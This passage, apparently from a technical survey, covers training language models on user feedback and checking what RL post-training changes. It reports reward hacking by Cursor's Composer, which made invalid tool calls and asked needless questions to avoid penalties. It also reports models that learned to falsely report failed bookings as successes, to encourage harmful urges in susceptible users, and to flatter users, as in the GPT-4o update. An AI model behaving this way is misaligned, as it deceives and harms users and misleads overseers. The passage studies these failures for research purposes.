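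| Presses thumbs up or a heart | Positive | A pleasing answer can be wrong |
| Says nothing | Zero | Satisfied and dissatisfied users both leave |

Users rarely give deliberate praise. On Meta's chatbot, they put a heart on about 0.1% of the model's messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Complaints and corrections are much more common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 26.5% of messages repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

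### When to make a suggestion

An assistant that completes code as a programmer types also has to decide when to show nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a, a rejected one costs b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept the suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

p · a − (1 − p) · b

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when its chance of acceptance, p, is greater than b / (a + b), where a is the reward for an accepted suggestion and b is the penalty for a rejected one. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the example of +0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection, which puts the threshold at 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. A developer who wants fewer interruptions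 can raise the penalty. If the reward and penalty are equal, the model should show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 50%.

The model never has to output p, because the policy gradient makes the model more likely to show a suggestion in situations where users tend to accept. Training requires some randomness in whether suggestions are shown, because a suggestion that nobody sees gives no evidence of whether users would have accepted it.

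A separate filter could do the same job at runtime. Jain and colleagues describe one that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model to use what it had learned about the code and produce fewer bad suggestions.

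### Cursor's Tab and Composer

The figures for both of Cursor's systems come from the company's own posts, which give no margins of error.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Training is on-policy, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version and wait for users to react. Jain and colleagues report that this takes 1.5 to 2 hours for each version. The actual reward is more complicated than the example and takes the size of a suggestion into account.

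The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely that they had fewer to reject. This helps users concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model became better at writing code.

Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from Composer's interactions with users, turns them into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that in a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied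 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

Cursor also describes two exploits that emerged during training. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor penalized failed attempts but not invalid calls, so training made invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

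The second exploit was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking a question and editing nothing. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab's reward gives a zero for showing nothing, which teaches the model to keep quiet when it should, but a similar zero in Composer's reward let the model avoid difficult work.

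Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating easier to catch than a simulator does, because people with work to finish don't put up with it. This is plausible for failures that users can see and the company measures. But both exploits began in the software that turned behaviour into rewards, which users could not directly correct.

### Learning from conversations

Users' complaints often explain what was wrong with an answer, and Jin and colleagues use these explanations in a method they call user-guided rewrites. When a user repeats a request with feedback, the model uses the feedback to revise its earlier answer. DPO then trains on the two answers, with the revision as the preferred one. A second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them against a description of the user's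 preferences drawn from their earlier conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both ways. OpenAI's o3 then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how the user would rate them.

| Training | Answers preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
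| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore who the user is | 47.9% |
| Rewards tailored to the user | 51.3% |

User-guided rewrites gained 19.5 points. Rewrites made without the feedback gained 13.8, so the feedback itself added 5.7. In a small study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

The data were less natural than the method's name suggests. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so the users had been reacting to different answers from the ones the model revised. This may be one reason filtering mattered so much. User-guided rewrites produced a gain of 23.4 points with a quality filter and 2.5 points without one.

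Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics. They had no real conversations for this, so they simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on feedback from conversations improved scores on MTBench, a test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend suspect that such tests don't measure all of the benefit. They had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, both with and without seeing the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

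An AI judge then compared the two revisions in each case where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. It preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If this is typical, an AI judge that filters training data may discard some of the most useful corrections. The evidence is limited because a second AI judge decided which complaints had been resolved, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiment also tested revising answers rather than training on them.

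Much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't mean everyone's pasta recipes should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only 47.9% of the negative feedback they found should change the answer for everyone. Jin and colleagues' descriptions of individual users are one way to handle the rest.

### Learning from the code that users keep

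A programmer's decision to accept or reject a code suggestion shows whether it was good enough, but not what would have been better. After a rejection, programmers usually write the right code themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses that code as the training target for a completion tool at Tencent.

When the code-completion tool receives a request, it records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code in the gap between them as the programmer types, accepts suggestions and edits. Once the programmer moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding text, the code in the gap becomes the training target. A language model trims it to the piece the programmer needed at the moment of the request, and another check removes faulty code, passwords and personal data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains the completion model on these targets, so users' behaviour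 determines the examples but is never converted into a numerical reward.

Some examples have an empty target, which teaches the model to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty target for every ten others worked best. With more than that, the model made too few suggestions.

Over five months, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so the model had not merely learned the habits of Tencent's programmers. The internal result compares different months and combines many changes to the data processing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of user data. Dong and colleagues also point out that the code a user leaves behind may be a quick hack. Similarly, if a tired programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion, the model can then be trained on its own output.

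The 50,000 examples were a modest amount of data, less than 2% of one day's requests. The tool had over 10,000 daily users who each made about 273 requests a day, or some 2.7 million in total.

### When a model improves and when it decays

Most of these experiments measure one round of training or a few. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model every night for weeks. The model had 0.6 billion parameters in most experiments and 1.7 billion in some. It attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting up to a year, all with simulated users.

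In the simulated shop WebShop, a model trained only on attempts whose true outcome was good rose from about 13 points out of 100 to 62 in a week, and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts reached 55 in a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second. Seeing the user's reaction before judging did not help. Models trained that way averaged 5 points after a year, with three of the five at zero.

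Kongsilp then trained a separate model to score the users' reactions. One version scored polite give-ups as praise. In one case, the agent bought nothing, the shopper thanked it for trying and left, and this version gave the reaction its top score. Three of five lives learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to those trained on true outcomes, but declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60 for unknown reasons. Almost all their lessons were correct, but there were only about two a day. Kongsilp also designed the later version with the earlier failure in mind, so its success on the same simulated users is less impressive.

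Even when read accurately, users' reactions were misleading if the users didn't know the outcome. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer cannot see whether the agent changed the booking correctly. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for failed attempts, and 80% of the attempts accepted for training had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of the successful attempts involved airline tasks.

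Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, the share of failed attempts in the training data had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate reader, the model trained on a failed attempt that night in seven, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3 points.

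The models were very small, and in the shop they mostly learned just to complete a purchase. The practical lessons are still reasonable. A developer should learn from a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, skip unclear reactions, and add verified outcomes where they exist.

### When users reward what pleases them

Users can also approve of an answer that is bad for them. Training on paid labellers' rankings can teach flattery too (discussed in a later section), but the problem may be worse with users because they judge answers about their own plans, opinions and feelings.

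Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of the messages from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart, then used it to train the chatbot alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was near the overall 0.1%, the larger increase is from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 13. The model became more cheerful, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

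The reward model also penalised justified refusals, since users rarely give refusals a heart. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for the reward, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot had learned to imitate those endings.

**The GPT-4o update.** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious case. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding this behaviour in check, and that user feedback probably amplified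 the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test of the new reward by itself.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

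The live test was poorly suited to catching this fault, because asking whether users like a model cannot reveal that it has become sycophantic. Han and colleagues' reward model has the same limitation when used as a check before release. Its predictions of the rate of hearts across ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates, but it does not measure whether the hearts were deserved. Han and colleagues recommend using it only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

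**Targeting susceptible users.** In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They used KTO, which resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each conversation instead of a ranked pair. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new feedback.

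In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged it. The model learned to do so within a few rounds. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Training Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters led to the same kinds of harm.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when their background did not describe them as gullible.

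A simplified calculation shows why targeting susceptible users increases reward. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of honest advice, and the other two approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice gets 98% approval, giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 2%, and giving each group the response it prefers gets 100%. The two-point gain over honest advice for everyone is small enough for a company to miss, but in a conversation with a susceptible user, switching from honest advice to harmful encouragement raises the reward from 0 to 1.

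Williams and colleagues designed these settings to produce the effect, and the users were simulated. Their results show that a model can learn such a strategy through ordinary training on approval when the strategy exists, but they don't show how many real users would reward it.

### Remedies and how far they worked

Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, without reducing the harmful behaviour much. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were unreliable even without the safety data, since the trained model scored no worse than the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

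Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, though unevenly. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. In the settings where users asked for encouragement or political agreement, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

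Combining several rewards limits the damage from training on hearts, but it also makes the increase in hearts smaller. Han and colleagues first tried filtering out data that taught the reward model to score refusals low. This did little, so they relied on the separate safety reward. They preferred the version with the smaller weight on hearts, which kept more of the model's helpfulness but gave up about two thirds of the increase in hearts.

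Another idea is to reward satisfaction over a longer period. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are much harder to predict from a single response. Returning is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people return to things they depend on as well as things that help them.

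OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. These changes are probably the most direct response to what went wrong, but they depend on the company acting when testers are uneasy and users seem happy.

### Consent, privacy and unrepresentative users

Pressing Tab to finish a line of code does not mean a programmer has agreed to have a model trained on that code, which may belong to an employer. Frequent deployment also raises a question of consent, because users try each new checkpoint before anyone knows how it behaves with real people.

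The privacy risk depends on what the model learns from. A method like Echo trains the model to reproduce what users wrote, so a password the filter misses could reappear in someone else's editor. Dong and colleagues say data from live sessions need rigorous anonymisation. Kongsilp chose small models partly because they can be trained on the user's device, so the user's reactions stay there.

Users who react are an unrepresentative sample of all users. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, so a reward based on them provides little information about the rest. A few heavy users can also dominate the logs. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from 10 users, and the model trained on the larger group was better.

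## Checking what the training changed in the model's behaviour

Training a model on one task can change its answers on any other, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. A higher reward does not show these other changes. To find them, a developer keeps a copy of the model from before training, gives both versions the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and compares the answers.

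| Test | What to measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained task | Success on new problems of the same kind, in one try and in many | Whether the model learned the task or a quirk of the verifier |
| Unseen tasks | Success on harder, recombined and unrelated tasks | How the model does on tasks nobody thought to include |
| Old abilities | Scores on standard tests from before training | Abilities that no standard test covers |
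| Variety | Number of different good answers to one prompt | Whether users miss the answers that disappeared |
| Honesty towards the user | Answers with and without the user's mistaken opinion in the prompt | Flattery about plans and feelings, which have no answer key |

Small tests are noisy. With 100 problems and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Comparing results on each problem before and after training helps, because the two versions may solve different problems even when their scores are the same.

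### One try and many tries

If a model's success rate rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the old ones more consistently. Researchers disagree about which of these reinforcement learning mostly does. They usually test it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per try,

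pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 10% chance of success per try gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. A 1% chance per try gives 47%, and a 0.1% chance gives 6%. A model that looks incapable in one try may therefore succeed quite often if it gets many tries.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it always solves one and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

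Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 tries. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm does not explain the pattern.

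A model can also reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true for 23 of the 25 that the trained model had solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

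*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It counts a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that the trained models then stay ahead of the base models at every k, the number of tries per problem. Yue and colleagues' manual check covered too few problems to settle this.

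Later evidence from a small model supports their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) covers 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries, which is not very surprising, since it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, though longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

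### When training adds an ability

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose a task that the base model could not do. The model had to write programs for a factory puzzle in a programming language the researchers had invented. The base model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test problems in 128 tries each.

Training with a pass/fail reward didn't improve the model, because there is no update when every attempt in a group fails. Partial credit for each test case a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. The researchers then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the pass/fail reward. Fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. Anyone who had stopped at step 400 would have concluded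 that the model couldn't learn the task. At the paper's default of 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps took about 346,000 attempts.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the output limit. With 1,024 tries, the model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it solved hard problems reliably within 16 tries.

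The model had learned to combine rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Nobody had shown the model such shortcuts, and because the researchers knew every rule, they could check that the shortcuts were valid. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked faster at first but then levelled off. That method trains the model to copy every step in a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also uses failed attempts that contain such steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits.

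These findings conflict less with Yue and colleagues' than the debate suggests. The string model already knew the individual rules, and the factory model needed partial credit before it could learn from success. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar middle position, in which training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

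Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, suggest how to predict whether a rare behaviour will take hold. They trained very small models on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but the right move after repeated failures is to switch to another tool. They varied how often the training games showed this switch. When it was rare, a reinforcement learning run usually learned it either for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none.

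The best predictor of whether a run would learn to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the model before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. When switches made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. But at 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four to eight times as many attempts.

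If a behaviour succeeds in 1% of attempts and attempts are sampled in groups of 8, it takes about 3,600 attempts to produce 35 groups with at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 35,000. These figures are rough, because the threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the training settings. But they show why a short training run may seem to prove that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

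Agents can also gain from learning to use what they find. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first, for example to find a film's director and then look up the director's nationality. With 64 tries, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. With one try, the original was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%, and together these results reverse the pattern that Yue and colleagues found.

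Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. After training, the model could solve five questions it could not solve before, and could no longer solve one that it previously could. If training had made no difference and each of these six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning had a different effect from supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions is stronger. Only the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine of the questions, and only the fine-tuned model could solve one other. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

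For a product that shows users one answer, pass@1 matters most. Pass@k matters if a program can check many answers and pick a good one, or if the developer plans further reinforcement learning, which needs some successful answers to learn from.

### Unseen tasks

Sun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unseen problem: harder versions of a trained task, new combinations of trained skills, and problems that need a different approach. Their models did well on the first two kinds, though less well as complexity grew, and poorly on the third. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found transfer to new combinations. Their models had to reach a target number by arithmetic. After training, the models could handle more numbers and new forms of expression, although some forms remained difficult.

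Models that improve at separate skills do not always get better at combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but did not improve it on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

Transfer between whole environments is harder still. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a January 2026 study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They repeated each 150-step run three times and averaged the last four checkpoints. In the main comparison, the model started with supervised fine-tuning on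 examples from every environment except Sokoban.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Success rose sharply in the training environment (in bold) and fell in all twelve other combinations of training and test environments. It fell even when the two environments were similar. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but training in ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld more than training in Sokoban did.

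Liu and colleagues noticed that SciWorld and Sokoban, the two environments that did the least damage, required long plans and gave the agent a fair amount of text at each step. Four environments are too few to establish a cause, so they tested the effect of more text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. For the model trained in WebShop, this raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, with smaller gains in the other two environments. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. For example, when training in ALFWorld began from a different checkpoint, the added details raised success in WebShop from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered it in Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%.

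Written reasoning had a larger effect. The agent trained in ALFWorld had a 30.5% success rate in WebShop if it wrote out its thoughts before acting during training, and 1.0% if it didn't. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld might have missed the problem, because the agent trained from the other checkpoint did slightly better there without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). Several agents also did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

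The supervised start protected performance in the environments it covered. Training in Sokoban cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0% without the supervised start, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Performance in Sokoban, which was not in the supervised data, was not protected. Training in WebShop left success in Sokoban almost unchanged without the supervised start, but reduced it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Developers should therefore include the environments where the agent will work in the supervised data, or keep the mixture broad if they don't know which environments those will be.

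A skill can transfer even when the subject changes. Cook and colleagues' model learned to use a teacher's feedback in mathematics and then used feedback better in programming. To test for such transfer, a developer should keep the form of the interaction and change the subject. A copy trained on the same problems without feedback makes a good control, because it shows how much of the gain comes from extra practice at reasoning. (Misbehaviour can also spread from a trained task to unrelated ones, as the next section explains.)

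### Old abilities

Reinforcement learning can damage old abilities, as InstructGPT's lower scores on standard tests showed, but it often does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used each method with many settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most of all after training on mathematics.

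The likely reason is that on-policy training reinforces answers the model already gives, while supervised data can train it to give quite different ones. In a toy version of the experiment, a network saw a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it initially gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 20% and odd digits 30%. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps the proportions between the correct answers, which gives 71% for "4" and 29% for "8". Reinforcement learning tends to end near such a solution. A supervised dataset might instead label every even digit "8". Both policies are always right, but the average log-ratio that the KL penalty uses is 0.36 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

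This distance from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% with language models. The distance seemed to matter more than the algorithm. In the toy task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the distance as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

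*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy data reduced forgetting, but the link between forgetting and distance was weaker. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Measuring the distance requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer can use it as a warning sign during training, but still has to run the old tests.

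A method that causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning can still cause some, as Liu and colleagues' agents show. Liu and colleagues also used tests closer to the trained task than Shenfeld and colleagues did. An agent that has learned to act one way in a simulated kitchen may carry that habit into a shop, where it does harm, while its general knowledge stays intact. Zhai and colleagues' model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after search training, but afterwards it could solve three new problems and could no longer solve three others.

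### Variety of output

A developer can test variety by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how many differ in substance. Zhai and colleagues did this with search queries. In 64 attempts at each question, the original model used an average of 40.1 different sequences of queries, compared with 45.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 14.7 for the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's behaviour, and a small set of expert demonstrations can narrow it a great deal.

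In Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its output was as random as the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model when both had many attempts at each problem (large k). More random wording evidently did not bring back the missing solutions, so a useful test has to count different correct solutions rather than different sentences. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

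Training on preferences also reduces variety, because it pushes the model towards always giving the kind of answer most people prefer, as in the earlier example of a 70/30 split. If training reached its optimum at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, even a 55/45 preference for longer answers would multiply the odds of a longer answer by more than 20,000.

### Agreement, length and calibration

Training can make a model sycophantic if labellers slightly prefer answers that agree with them. To measure this, a developer can ask the same factual questions with no opinion from the user, with a wrong opinion and with a right one. If the model is correct 80% of the time with no opinion, 60% with a wrong one and 95% with a right one, it is following the user's opinion. Without the right opinions, a model that ignored users altogether would get a perfect score.

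The developer runs this test before and after each stage of training to check whether the feedback caused the fault. A comparison of this kind showed that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 doubled during its preference stage. This could have happened without anyone rewarding flattery. Many of the preference pairs favoured the response from the larger of two models, so any difference in how readily those models agree with users would have entered the training data. The result concerns one small open model from 2025 and is weak evidence of how sycophantic larger or newer models are.

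Questions with an answer key also miss the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, such as praise for a bad plan. One way to test for this is to show the model the same plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and compare its assessments.

Training on feedback can change the length of a model's answers, which is easy to measure but also easy to overlook. Praise for conciseness shortened the answers of Luo and colleagues' model, and a preference for detail would lengthen them. If people or an AI judge prefer the trained model, the developer should repeat the comparison using only pairs of answers of similar length. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from length, but even if it remains, it may still come from style.

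Training can also change calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Testing this usually takes many questions, but in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' game the right level of confidence is known exactly. A working key fails 20% of the time by bad luck, and in 5% of cases the lock has changed so that the key never works. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

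0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The true probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the other tool 22% and 56% of the time, within one percentage point of the true probabilities. After training, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. They won more often, because the best policy is to commit to the more likely explanation, but how often they chose each tool no longer reflected how uncertain the situation was.

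The models here were tiny and were rewarded for winning rather than for pleasing a labeller. Still, any reward that depends only on the final choice encourages a model to commit to one. Preference training can also change how confident a model sounds, as when InstructGPT learned to hedge on simple questions. A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can therefore change separately, and a developer who relies on either needs to check it against actual accuracy after training.

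## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the reward

A reward is a substitute for something the developer wants but can't measure directly. For example, a reward model substitutes for people's judgment, and a set of tests substitutes for full confirmation that a program works. Training searches for outputs that score well, and the update is the same even if the score is higher than the output deserves. A more thorough search therefore finds more good outputs and also more bad outputs that the reward scores too highly.

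Suppose the score is the true quality of an output plus an independent error, both normally distributed around 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an output with score c then has an expected quality of

c · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Training on such a reward is inefficient, but quality still rises with the score. Real errors are often worse because they depend on the kind of output. If people usually ranked longer answers higher, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then write answers longer than any that people ranked, and past some point the extra words lower the quality while the score keeps rising.

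### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking true quality during training would take a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead treated InstructGPT's reward model as the true measure of quality, or "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. For this they used either PPO (mostly without a KL penalty) or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects one.

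The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against the KL divergence, the average of the log-ratio in the KL penalty. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows

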